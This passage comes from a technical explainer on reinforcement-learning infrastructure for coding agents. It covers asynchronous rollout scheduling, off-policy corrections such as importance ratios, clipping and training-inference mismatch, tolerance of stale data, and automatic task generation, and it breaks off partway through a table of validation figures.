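Under a synchronous schedule, a cycle takes 28 + 8 = 36 minutes. The eight slots have 8 × 36 = 288 minutes of capacity and use 80, so they are idle 72% of the time. The trainer works for 8 of the 36 minutes and is idle 78% of the time.

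The simplest asynchronous schedule generates one batch while the trainer processes the previous one. The 8 minutes of training then no longer add to the total time, but each batch still waits for its slowest attempt. A continuous schedule instead starts a new attempt in a slot as soon as the old one ends. If later attempts have the same mix of lengths, they average 10 minutes each, so the eight slots complete eight attempts every 10 minutes.

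| Schedule | Time per update | Rollout slots idle | Trainer idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 36 minutes | 72% | 78% |
| Asynchronous, batch by batch | 28 minutes | 64% | 71% |
| Asynchronous, continuous | 10 minutes | 0% | 20% |

The continuous schedule produces 3.6 times as many updates as the synchronous one on the same hardware, but some of its data is out of date because the weights change two or three times during the 28-minute attempt. Out-of-date data can harm learning. The example exaggerates the waste a little, because slots on a real GPU share its capacity, so the last attempts speed up as the others finish.

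### Why asynchronous trainers still wait

Real asynchronous runs often fall well short of the last row. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained large open models on coding tasks with several open-source systems. In three asynchronous runs, the trainer spent 30%, 60% and 74% of its time waiting for rollouts. Alibaba's production run had five rollout GPUs for every training GPU, and waiting still took up to 62% of a cycle.

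One common remedy is to start more attempts than the trainer needs and stop the rest once enough have finished. Gao and colleagues made rollouts up to 1.62 times as fast this way. But in the run where the trainer waited 30% of the time, the system threw away 60% of the attempts it started. This method also tends to discard long attempts, which may be a problem if the hardest tasks need them. Another option is to save unfinished attempts and resume them later, which means keeping their sandboxes alive in the meantime.

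Task difficulty also affects hardware use. In the run with 74% waiting time, all 16 of the model's attempts succeeded for 55% of the problems. Those attempts provided no training signal, so the system filtered them out, and the trainer could process data five times as fast as useful data arrived. Harder tasks might have helped that run more than faster GPUs.

### Prefill and decode

Generating a rollout involves two kinds of computation. In *prefill*, the model reads text that already exists, such as the task or the result of a tool call, so the GPU can process many tokens at once and is limited by how fast it can calculate. In *decode*, the model writes its reasoning and next action one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for every token but does relatively little calculation with them, so the speed of its memory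 is the limit. Decoding many attempts together is more efficient because each pass over the weights then produces a token for every attempt.

Adding GPUs helps less than one might expect, partly because each copy of the model then has fewer attempts to serve but still has to read the same weights for every token. In *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), increasing the number of rollout GPUs from 16 to 24 reduced rollout time by only 10.3%.

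A chatbot reads a question and writes an answer, while an agent has to read something new after every action. The GPU can store its intermediate results for earlier text in a *KV cache*, so it only has to process the new part, but tool results still add up. In one interval that Zhu and colleagues measured during coding attempts, the model read 96.7% of the tokens and wrote only 3.3%. Writing still took 73.5% of the time, so a written token took about 80 times as long as a read one. If the same GPU handles both reading (*prefill*) and writing (*decode*), each tool result that arrives delays other attempts that are still writing.

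The balance can shift during training as the model's behavior changes. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the average number of tool calls per attempt rose from 20 to 51, which increased the share of prefill.

### Matching the work to the hardware

RollArt, Gao and colleagues' system, uses different GPUs for different tasks. Nvidia's H800 calculates almost seven times as fast as its H20, but the H20 has slightly faster memory and costs about a third as much. The researchers compared two H800s with six H20s, which cost roughly the same. On FrozenLake, a game that takes 20 to 100 turns and so involves a lot of prefill, the H800s finished in as little as 53% of the H20s' time. On mathematics problems with few turns and long reasoning, the H20s finished in 49% to 79% of the H800s' time.

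Users of RollArt label each kind of task with the type of GPU that suits it. At roughly equal cost, a mixture of two GPU types made cycles 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as H800s alone. The labels are fixed, which works if each kind of task keeps its usual pattern of turns and response lengths, as it did in Alibaba's production run.

RollArt also moves scoring off the training cluster. Some tasks need a second language model to judge the result, and GPUs reserved for that model were busy only 6% of the time in one test. Sending the scoring to shared, on-demand servers freed four GPUs for rollouts and cut rollout time from 158 seconds to 77. Most of that gain probably came from using eight GPUs for rollouts instead of four.

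RollArt runs each attempt independently, so a slow tool delays only the attempt that called it. In tests with artificial delays averaging 10 seconds per turn, this made cycles 1.23 times as fast as when attempts advanced together if the delays were nearly uniform, and 2.27 times as fast if they varied widely.

Zhu and colleagues' PEARL system changes how it uses the GPUs during the run. It can put prefill (reading the input) and decode (generating the output) on separate GPUs, so that prefill no longer interrupts decode. But the system then has to copy the KV cache between GPUs, and one group may run short of capacity while the other has some to spare. Whether separation helps depends on the workload. On 16 GPUs, the best split outperformed shared GPUs by 9.7% with 32 attempts in a batch, but with 96 attempts, shared GPUs did better by 6.1%. PEARL predicts how long a batch would take under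 each arrangement and switches only if the expected saving is large enough.

PEARL also lends idle training GPUs to rollout. They take about 6 seconds to switch over and 3 to 4 seconds to return. The lending helps most when rollout GPUs are scarce. With four rollout GPUs, PEARL's throughput was 92% higher than the basic system's for one model and about 130% higher for another. With 8 to 16, the gain was between 9% and 28%.

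### Priority for long attempts

Heddle targets the slowest attempt in a batch. Most systems treat each action as a separate request, so an attempt goes to the back of the queue whenever a tool returns, and one with 50 actions queues 50 times. Long attempts lose the most time this way, and the batch can't end until they finish.

Heddle instead gives priority to the attempts with the most left to write, interrupting shorter ones if necessary. A small language model predicts how much each attempt has left. Attempts at the same task vary too much in length to predict this from the task alone, so Heddle updates the prediction after every action, usually while a tool is running.

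Giving the longest attempts priority reduces their queueing time $T_{\text{queue},i}$. Heddle also places them on less crowded GPUs, which lowers $\alpha_i$, and divides the model among more GPUs for them, which lowers $t$. Dividing the model this way speeds up each token but reduces the total number of tokens the cluster can produce, so Heddle uses fewer GPUs per copy of the model for short attempts. If the prediction for an attempt changes, Heddle can move the attempt and its KV cache to another GPU during a tool call.

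In the invented example, cutting the longest attempt from 28 minutes to 20 would shorten the synchronous cycle from 36 minutes to 28, even if every other attempt took two minutes longer. In tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, rollouts ran 1.1 to 1.26 times as fast under the priority rule as under other queueing rules. Better placement raised throughput by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, and dividing the model flexibly raised it by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

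### Rollout as a separate service

Many systems run the agent's attempts from inside the training program. In Nvidia's *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the trainer instead sends a task over the network to a rollout server, which prepares the sandbox, runs the agent, scores the result and returns the finished attempt with its reward. The trainer and server can run on different machines, and developers can replace one without rewriting the other.

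The server has separate workers for preparing sandboxes, running agents and scoring, so one worker can start the next sandbox while another spends several minutes running a test suite. The trainer discards any group in which every attempt gets the same reward, so the number of tasks it will need can't be predicted. It keeps requesting tasks until it has enough groups with differing rewards, then cancels the surplus attempts, which it can do at any time.

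The researchers removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time while training a 14-billion-parameter model. Rollout throughput fell by 32% without load balancing between the model servers, by 22% with a slower command-line tool, and by 19% when the trainer waited for surplus attempts to finish instead of cancelling them. However, a faster command-line tool would also help a system that runs rollouts inside the training program. The researchers did not time such a system against their own, so the main demonstrated benefit of separating rollouts from training is convenience. Training through the service did improve an 8-billion-parameter model, raising its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, from 9.6% to 18.0%.

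### Starting the update early

ThunderSync keeps the trainer busy without using outdated rollouts. The group comparison seems to rule this out, because an attempt's advantage depends on the group's average reward, which nobody knows until the last attempt finishes. But most of the trainer's work goes into computing $H_i$, the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $i$'s actions, and $H_i$ does not depend on the other attempts' rewards. With the simple advantage $R_i - \bar{R}$, the group's total contribution to the update is

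$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\, H_i = \sum_i R_i H_i - \bar{R} \sum_i H_i$$

The trainer can compute $H_i$ as soon as attempt $i$ has its reward and add it to the two running sums on the right. When the group has finished, it fills in $\bar{R}$. For example, if four attempts get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first sum is $H_1 + H_4$, the second is $H_1 + H_2 + H_3 + H_4$, and $\bar{R}$ is 0.5. Subtracting half the second sum from the first gives the four gradients weights of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, the same as in the ordinary calculation. If the method also divides by the standard deviation, the trainer can do that at the end.

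The weights change only after every attempt in the batch has finished, so the update is mathematically the same as in synchronous training, which is why Kang and colleagues call the method lossless. It uses slightly more memory, up to 122.8 GB per training GPU compared with 117.0 GB.

The rollout GPUs still have to wait for the slowest attempt. In the invented example, if the trainer needs one minute per attempt, it finishes one minute after the last attempt does. The cycle then takes 29 minutes, which is shorter than 36 but much longer than the continuous schedule's 10. The method saves most when rollout and training take equally long, because a perfect overlap then halves the cycle. They were nearly equal in the main experiment, where the synchronous schedule spent 650 seconds on rollout and scoring, then 646 seconds on training. With ThunderSync, only about 20 seconds of training remained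 after the last attempt.

### Rollouts per hour and score per hour

The published speed-ups of these systems are hard to compare because the tests used different baselines and measured different things:

| System | Workload | Baseline | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RollArt | Coding, web shopping, games and mathematics; 32-billion-parameter model; 128 GPUs | Improved synchronous schedule; batch-by-batch asynchronous schedule; AReaL, an earlier asynchronous system | Time per cycle | 2.05, 1.35 and 1.31 times as fast |
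| Heddle | Coding, search and mathematics; 8 to 32 billion parameters; 64 GPUs | Two versions of Verl; Slime (both open-source systems) | Rollout tokens per second | 1.1 to 2.5 times as many |
| PEARL | Coding; 8 and 30 billion parameters; up to 32 GPUs | RLBoost+, with access to the same GPUs | Rollout and training tokens per second | 5.8% to 36.3% more |
| ThunderSync | Coding; 27 billion parameters; 8 GPUs | Synchronous Verl | Time per cycle | 1.91 times as fast |
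| ProRL Agent | Coding; 14 billion parameters; 8 GPUs | The same system with one part removed | Rollout throughput | 1.2 to 1.5 times as high |

Reported speedups can depend heavily on the baseline. PEARL had 2.17 to 2.79 times the throughput of ROLL, but it also had up to 12 more rollout GPUs than ROLL's four. RollArt had 2.65 to 4.58 times the throughput of a plain synchronous schedule, but its own synchronous baseline already included several improvements, such as on-demand scoring.

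Heddle's figures cover only the rollout phase. If rollout takes 80% of a synchronous cycle, making rollout 2.5 times as fast makes the whole cycle only 1.9 times as fast.

More rollouts per hour don't guarantee a better model for the same money. The Heddle and PEARL papers report no task scores. Heddle's gains should carry over to learning in synchronous training, because it reschedules attempts without replacing them with outdated ones. PEARL's effect on learning is less certain because it trains asynchronously. The ProRL Agent paper gives scores before and after training but doesn't compare how quickly different designs reach them.

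Only the ThunderSync and RollArt papers compare scores over time. Kang and colleagues measured how often at least one of three attempts solved a task from SWE-bench Verified. ThunderSync reached 74.01% after 121.3 GPU-hours, while synchronous training needed 233.5 GPU-hours to reach the same score.

The batch-by-batch asynchronous schedule was almost as fast as ThunderSync (1.89 times the synchronous speed, against 1.91). After 128 GPU-hours, ThunderSync still scored 2.47 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 1.52 points higher on Terminal Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Because the speeds were so close, the most likely reason for the gap is that asynchronous training used outdated data.

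Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted RollArt's average score against training time. AReaL had slightly higher throughput than the batch-by-batch schedule and improved faster at first, but both took about as long to reach the target score of 0.85. The researchers attribute this to AReaL's use of more outdated long attempts. When they let RollArt's data fall two updates behind instead of one, the model again improved faster at first but took slightly longer to reach the target.

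## Learning from outdated or mismatched rollouts

The policy gradient formula assumes that the model being updated produced the rollouts. In practice, this assumption can fail for three reasons. An asynchronous trainer may have changed the weights since the rollout began. The software that generates rollouts may calculate slightly different probabilities from the training software, even when both load the same weights. The recorded rollout may also contain different tokens from those the model actually read and wrote. The data is then off-policy, and an uncorrected update moves the model in a somewhat wrong direction.

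### The importance ratio

Suppose an older version of the model, with parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$, produced the rollouts, and the trainer needs the average of some quantity $f(\tau)$ under the current version $\theta$. It can multiply and divide by the old probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[f(\tau)] = \sum_\tau p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\, f(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[w(\tau)\, f(\tau)\right]$$

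The fraction $w(\tau) = p_\theta(\tau)/p_{\text{old}}(\tau)$ is the importance ratio. A rollout that the current model is twice as likely to produce counts double. The environment's probabilities appear above and below the line and cancel, which leaves a product over the $T$ tokens that the model wrote:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

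Here $a_t$ is a single token and $s_t$ is all the text before it.

This correction is exact on average, but the product can become very large or very small. If every token is 1% more likely under the current model, a rollout of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If every token is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, which keeps most weights near 1 in short rollouts but not in long ones. Suppose each ratio is 1.01 or 0.99 with equal chance. Over 1,000 tokens, about two-thirds of rollouts have weights between 0.7 and 1.3. Over 100,000 tokens, the median weight is about 0.007, and 6% of the rollouts account for 94% of the total weight, so they largely determine the update.

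Most systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio $\rho_t$ and leave out the product. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a token's ratio corrects only for the probability of choosing that token given the preceding text, not for the probability of reaching that text. For example, if the old model usually opened the wrong file first and the current one rarely does, attempts that begin with the wrong file remain too common in the data.

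### Clipping, truncation and masking

Even the ratio for a single token can be extreme. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent asynchronously. Only about one token in 100,000 had a ratio above 2, but some ratios exceeded 500.

PPO and GRPO handle this by *clipping*. For a token with advantage $A$, they maximize

$$\min\left(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)$$

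where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. If a token has a positive advantage and the current model already gives it 1.3 times its old probability, the expression stays constant at $1.2A$. Its gradient is zero, so the token has no further effect. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8.

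*Truncation* also caps the ratio, but uses the capped value as a fixed weight on the gradient, so tokens above the cap still contribute. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a scientific model trained this way. *Masking* drops any token whose ratio exceeds a threshold. With a limit of 2, a token with a ratio of 500 gets a weight of 2 under truncation and 0 under masking.

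All these methods bias the update, so its average no longer equals the true gradient. But the update varies much less from batch to batch, because no single token can dominate it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, masking worked at least as well as truncation, which makes sense if ratios in the hundreds mostly reflect errors.

A range of 0.8 to 1.2 can also be too narrow for very outdated rollouts. Many of their ratios fall outside it, so clipping discards much of what the model could learn from them. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning but made training prone to collapse. Tokens from below-average attempts triggered the collapse when their probability had already fallen sharply since the old model wrote them. Lowering that probability further teaches the model little and can destabilize it.

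### Two engines, two probabilities

Training systems usually run the model in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates text quickly, and a training engine such as Megatron computes gradients. Computer arithmetic has limited precision, and the two engines round intermediate results differently and add numbers in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Even a synchronous system with no delay therefore trains on slightly off-policy data.

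The ratio for a token then has two parts:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta_{\text{old}})} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta_{\text{old}})}$$

The left fraction comes from the change in weights, and the right one comes from the difference between engines. A system that computes both probabilities in the training engine calculates only the left fraction, so it does not account for the engine mismatch.

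The mismatch is small on average but can be large for individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports probability differences of up to 1.0, where one engine gave a token a probability near 1 and the other near 0. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces training collapses to a few such tokens, or even one. Typically, such a token had a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and about 0.01 in the training engine, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the sequence differed by about 0.001. Strict filtering kept these tokens out of training, whereas other remedies only delayed the collapse by a few updates.

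Some of the mismatch is avoidable. The model in *Arctic-SWE* has layers that carry a running state from token to token. Its inference engine rounded this state after every token, so errors built up over a long attempt. Keeping the state and a few related values at higher precision cut the measured mismatch by about 60% without slowing generation. Sampling settings can also cause mismatch. Some engines exclude unlikely tokens before drawing one but report the probabilities from before the exclusion, so the trainer divides by the wrong probability. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the solution is to report the distribution the engine drew from.

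Researchers disagree about whether arithmetic is the main cause of the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows as training proceeds and is partly a failure of optimization. Lowering the learning rate when the average response length surged kept training stable and reduced the mismatch. *On the Origin and Evolution* divides the mismatch into a numerical part that stays roughly constant and a part that changes with the model. If this division is right, better arithmetic and smaller updates address different parts of the mismatch, and a system may need both.

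### How Composer 2 limits the mismatch

Cursor mainly tries to keep rollouts close to on-policy, so that there is less to correct. After every update, the trainer sends new weights to the inference engines, which can load them in the middle of an attempt. In the invented example with eight attempts, the longest takes 28 minutes and the continuous schedule updates the weights every 10 minutes. If that attempt starts just after an update, its first 10 minutes of text come from one version of the model, the next 10 from a second version and the last 8 from a third. Without mid-rollout updates, all 28 minutes would come from the first version. Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, but each transfer is only a few gigabytes because Cursor compresses the changes to the weights and sends only those.

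After a mid-rollout update, the KV cache still holds results from the old weights. Liu and colleagues discard the cache and recompute it for the whole attempt so far with the new weights. When they instead kept caches that were ten updates old, the model's next-token probabilities shifted 5.7 times as much as they did from ordinary rounding. A test of an earlier system, PipelineRL, showed little harm from keeping old caches, but it used single answers, which finish after fewer updates.

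Composer 2 is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its expert layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router scores them and sends each token to only a few. The model therefore uses about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token. This routing makes small numerical differences more serious. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can lead the inference engine to choose one and the training engine the other, so the token passes through different weights in each engine.

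*Routing replay* prevents this. During the rollout, the inference engine records which experts it used for every token in every layer, and the trainer uses the same experts when it recomputes the probabilities. The router still calculates its scores, so it can keep learning. If the router gives a recorded expert an implausibly low score, Cursor's trainer substitutes one of the router's own choices. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, this reduced the largest 1% of mismatches. Intern-S2-Preview's training also replays the routing, then masks tokens whose probabilities still differ too much.

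Cursor also matches the arithmetic between training and inference. Inference runs the expert layers in a 4-bit number format for speed, and the trainer uses the same format when it recomputes probabilities. Fast, approximate division in this step made training diverge after about a hundred updates, so Cursor uses exact division there. The inference engine doesn't run a backward pass, which calculates the gradients, so that pass can use higher precision.

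Cursor keeps the learning rule simple by training on each prompt only once and avoiding transformations that distort the advantages. It leaves out both the standard-deviation step and GRPO's length normalization, which divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. With that division, a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of −0.5 contributes −0.0005 per token, while a 10,000-token attempt with the same advantage contributes −0.00005, so training does less to discourage the long failure.

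Liu and colleagues tested similar choices on SWE-bench Verified. Giving every rollout equal weight regardless of length lowered the score by 3.4 percentage points. Dividing by the standard deviation lowered it by 1.7 points on average, which is within the roughly 2-point spread between runs, but that run also became unstable late in training. Unlike Cursor's training, Intern-S2-Preview's reasoning training still divides by length.

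Composer 2's training also includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If samples come from distribution $q$ and $p$ is the distribution for comparison, then with $r = p(x)/q(x)$,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[-\log r]$$

The trainer has to estimate this average from samples. The estimator $k_1 = -\log r$ follows the definition directly. Many open-source systems use $k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r$ instead. Both are correct on average, because $r$ averages 1 under $q$, and $k_3$ varies less when the distributions are close:

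| $r$ | $k_1$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −0.00995 | 0.00005 |
| 500 | −6.2 | 492.8 |

The second row shows the weakness of $k_3$. Because $k_3$ contains $r$ itself, one token with a huge ratio can dominate the estimate. Cursor uses $k_1$, which is noisier when the models agree but grows only with the logarithm of the ratio when they disagree.

### Recording the tokens the model saw

All these corrections require the exact tokens the model generated. An agent's harness (the software that supplies its prompts and tools) usually exchanges text with the model, and converting that text back into tokens doesn't always reproduce the original ones. For example, the model may have written "unzip" as two tokens, "un" and "zip", while the conversion produces a single token. The trainer would then calculate the probability of a token the model never chose.

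*Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with logs from production coding agents. These agents also call the model in the background, for example to summarize a long conversation or update a memory file. In an ordinary log, these calls look like work on the task, so training could reward or penalize them by mistake.

The researchers connected KCoder, a production coding agent, to their training system through an adapter that behaves like an ordinary model service. For each request, the adapter converts the prompt into tokens and sends exactly those tokens to the inference engine. It then returns the answer as text and stores the tokens with their probabilities. A special training mode switches off KCoder's background calls. An automatic test checks this by running a session with one tool call, and it fails unless the agent sends exactly two requests.

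When an attempt ends, the software links the successive calls and checks whether the tokens still match. Only tokens it can trace to a recorded model output count in the update. The adapter rejects any request that isn't marked as coming from either the main agent or a helper agent.

*Train What You Deploy* compares two rules for masking tokens within the same pipeline, so its scores don't show how much accurate recording improves learning. With a new rule that bounds the mismatch more strictly, the smaller model solved 37 of 100 tasks and the larger one solved 44, compared with 34 and 41 under the standard rule. These three-task differences could easily be due to chance, because each model had only one training run per rule.

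*Intern-S2-Preview* extends exact recording to several agents, including Claude Code and OpenHands. As a conversation grows, the system reuses the stored tokens and tokenizes only the new text. It keeps the actions, observations and reward in one record, and the token IDs, probabilities and expert choices in another. The second record is a tree, so calls that begin with the same text share one copy of that text.

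Before training, the system joins the two records by session and segment so it can apply a reward or penalty to the exact tokens responsible. For example, if an attempt succeeds despite an invalid tool call, the system can withhold credit from that call's tokens and still reinforce the rest. It also records which version of the model generated each token, because an attempt may pause while the model is updated and then continue with the new weights.

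Even with exact tokens, training can reinforce malformed output if the harness silently repairs it. For example, if a malformed tool call contains `ls` to list files and then `rm -rf build` to delete a folder, common parsers keep only the last command and run the deletion. If the attempt later succeeds, training reinforces the malformed call. Liu and colleagues tested four public training systems on 13 kinds of malformed output, and each system still ran a command for most of the kinds it could be tested on.

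They then trained an agent repeatedly on 160 tasks that it could already solve occasionally, to see whether it could learn them and keep its gains. When the system checked only the repaired calls, success reached 74.5% before it began to collapse. Checking the raw tokens as well prevented the collapse, and success held at around 80%. After the researchers also corrected the arithmetic, the caches and the scheduling, success rose to about 96%. These scores are on the training tasks, so they show that the agent could keep what it learned, but not that it would do as well on new tasks.

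### How much delay training tolerates

Several experiments vary staleness on purpose. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with data that was 0, 8, 16 or 32 updates old. Training with current data stayed stable. The runs with data 8, 16 and 32 updates old collapsed after about 220, 150 and 130 updates and did not recover. Before each collapse, successive gradients began to point in similar directions, whereas with current data they were nearly at right angles. A likely explanation is that old rollouts don't reflect changes the trainer has already made, so the trainer repeats those changes and overshoots. Shrinking the repeated part of each gradient kept training stable.

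The number of updates is an incomplete measure of delay, because a small learning rate changes the model less per update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics and sent new weights to the inference engine every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models:

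| Learning rate | Weights sent every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the interval and the learning rate. Runs were stable when the product was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate.

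Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate doubled the time, so a lower rate can make an unstable run look stable for longer without fixing it. At an interval of 32, a run at a rate of $10^{-7}$ collapsed after 320 updates, while one at $8 \times 10^{-8}$ survived about 1,400. The timings are approximate because the researchers could detect a collapse only when they sent new weights. Most settings had only one run. An 8-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern at an interval of 16, although it lasted twice as long at each unstable rate.

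These runs used GRPO without any correction for staleness. With a correction, models can tolerate much older data. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, 2025) limited the average squared size of the importance weights, which suppresses extreme ratios but leaves most tokens unaffected. With this limit, training on data at least 256 updates old worked as well as training on current data across six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

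Delay can also slow learning without causing a collapse. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different caps on the age of the data. Higher caps slowed early learning, most clearly when the cap was eight updates. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) studies a form of staleness that also occurs in synchronous training, when the trainer uses one batch for several updates. Accuracy fell for all three learning rules it tested as updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. For coding agents, even one update of delay may matter. Kang and colleagues found an advantage for current data with ThunderSync, and it also appeared in a second training method, in which another model scores each token instead of a verifier scoring the whole attempt. With that method, current data led by 1.27 and 2.02 percentage points.

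Some of this delay is avoidable. The mean age of a rollout's tokens has two parts, one from updates made while the model is still writing and one from updates made while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. Li, Ling and colleagues reduced the wait by discarding surplus rollouts whenever too many had accumulated. Discarding only the oldest would remove too many hard problems, which take longer to solve, so their method also checks how much the model's probabilities have changed since it wrote the text. In the same training time, average accuracy was 18.7% higher than with no filtering.

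In training logs that *DORA* (2026) examines, responses one update old were as good as current ones on problems of equal difficulty. They seemed worse overall because harder problems had produced longer responses, which were more likely to span an update. This result doesn't show that a model learns equally well from the older responses.

Most of these experiments used mathematics problems, and there is less evidence from long agent tasks. Liu and colleagues found no clear difference in their coding agent's scores when they raised the maximum rollout age from four updates to eight. But the average age rose only from 2.3 to 2.4 updates, so the test provides little evidence about data that is eight updates old. The main benefit was that the share of rollouts discarded for age fell from 1.8% to 0.1%. Better load balancing had a larger effect. One inference engine had been handling 186 requests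 while others had 8, and spreading the work evenly cut the average age from 3.1 updates to 2.0 and nearly halved the time per update.

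## Producing tasks and automatic rewards in bulk

A trainer that records every token exactly will still teach the wrong behaviour if the rewards are wrong. The reward comes from the task, and a large run needs many thousands of tasks, more than people can write by hand. Developers therefore generate tasks automatically and discard many of them.

### What makes a task trainable

A task needs a starting state, an instruction and a way to score the result. For the 29 February bug, these are a copy of the faulty code, the bug report and a test suite. The current model must also succeed at the task sometimes but not always, because a group of attempts with equal rewards gives no training signal.

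The wording of the instructions can move a task into or out of the useful range. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) gives the example of Calendar Gym, a set of scheduling tasks from the company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions named each calendar by its exact identifier, but about 40% of the time when the instructions for the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

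Unsuitable difficulty can rule out more tasks than technical faults do. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, prepared tasks for a coding agent from OpenSWE, a public collection:

| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 36,884 |
| After rules on validity, variety and complexity | 22,806 |
| After checking that the sandbox builds and the verifier works | 21,681 |
| After keeping tasks that a model solved in one, two or three of four attempts | 2,699 |

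Most of the tasks that failed the last test were too hard. The screening model never solved 72.7% of the tasks it tried and always solved 13.4%. To test whether screening mattered, the researchers trained on 951 screened tasks and, separately, on 951 random unscreened ones. Training on the screened tasks raised the model's success rate on held-out tasks to an average of 67.1%, while training on the unscreened ones did not change it.

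Four attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A task that the model solves 5% of the time still has a 19% chance of passing the screen. The right difficulty also changes as the model improves. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the share of groups without a training signal rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last, because the model had begun to succeed on every attempt at more of the tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Composer 2.5 also came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run.

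### Turning existing code into tasks

Open-source projects keep a record of every change, so their histories contain many problems with known solutions. To make a task, a program finds a bug fix that came with new tests, goes back to the version just before it, and builds a container with the libraries that version needs. The bug report becomes the instruction, and the new tests become the verifier. At least one test must fail before the fix and pass after it. SWE-rebench-V2, a collection from the company Nebius, has 32,079 such tasks in 20 programming languages.

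Some fixes have no usable bug report, so R2E-Gym, from the University of California, Berkeley, generates a description of the problem from the code change. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, R2E-Gym uses only changes of at most 100 lines and five files, excluding tests, because larger ones are harder to reproduce reliably.

Another method is to insert bugs into a working project. SWE-smith, from Stanford and Princeton, keeps a bug as a task if it makes a passing test fail. Its collection has 88,130 tasks, and one project can supply hundreds that all use the same libraries.

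Cursor's feature deletion produces larger tasks. An agent receives a codebase with many tests and removes the code for one feature, leaving the rest of the program working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and it succeeds if the feature's tests pass. The original code shows that a solution exists, and nobody has to write new tests. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and feature deletion was one of several methods used to generate them.

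DeepSeek has agents build whole environments and save them as disks that other sandboxes can start from. According to Huang and colleagues, the building agents have to follow rules that limit the load on shared machines, and an internal platform checks the quality of each environment before it is used for training. The building agents and the agents in training have separate accounts, and DeepSeek deletes leftover files that might contain the answer before saving the disk.

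Huang and colleagues don't report how many of these environments pass the checks, but *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* gives figures for two other systems. In AgentWorldModel, which generates databases and tools for agents to use, more than 85% of environments built successfully on the first try. An environment that builds may still contain an impossible task. Endless Terminals, which generates command-line tasks, had a strong model try each task 16 times and dropped those the model never solved, which removed about half of the tasks that had built correctly. Some of the dropped tasks may have been possible but too hard for that model.

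### How many tasks survive validation

In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced the release of more than 365,000 tasks from 23 collections. Prime Intellect, which provides sandboxes and training infrastructure, made them all available through one programming interface. About 198,000 are software engineering tasks, 137,600 are search tasks and 28,600 are command-line tasks.

The company tests coding tasks in two ways. First it runs the verifier on the untouched starting state, where the tests must fail. Then it applies the reference solution, and the tests must pass. It retries failures up to ten times, to separate tests that always fail from those that fail at random. The share of tasks that survived varied widely:

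| Collection | Before | After | Share kept |
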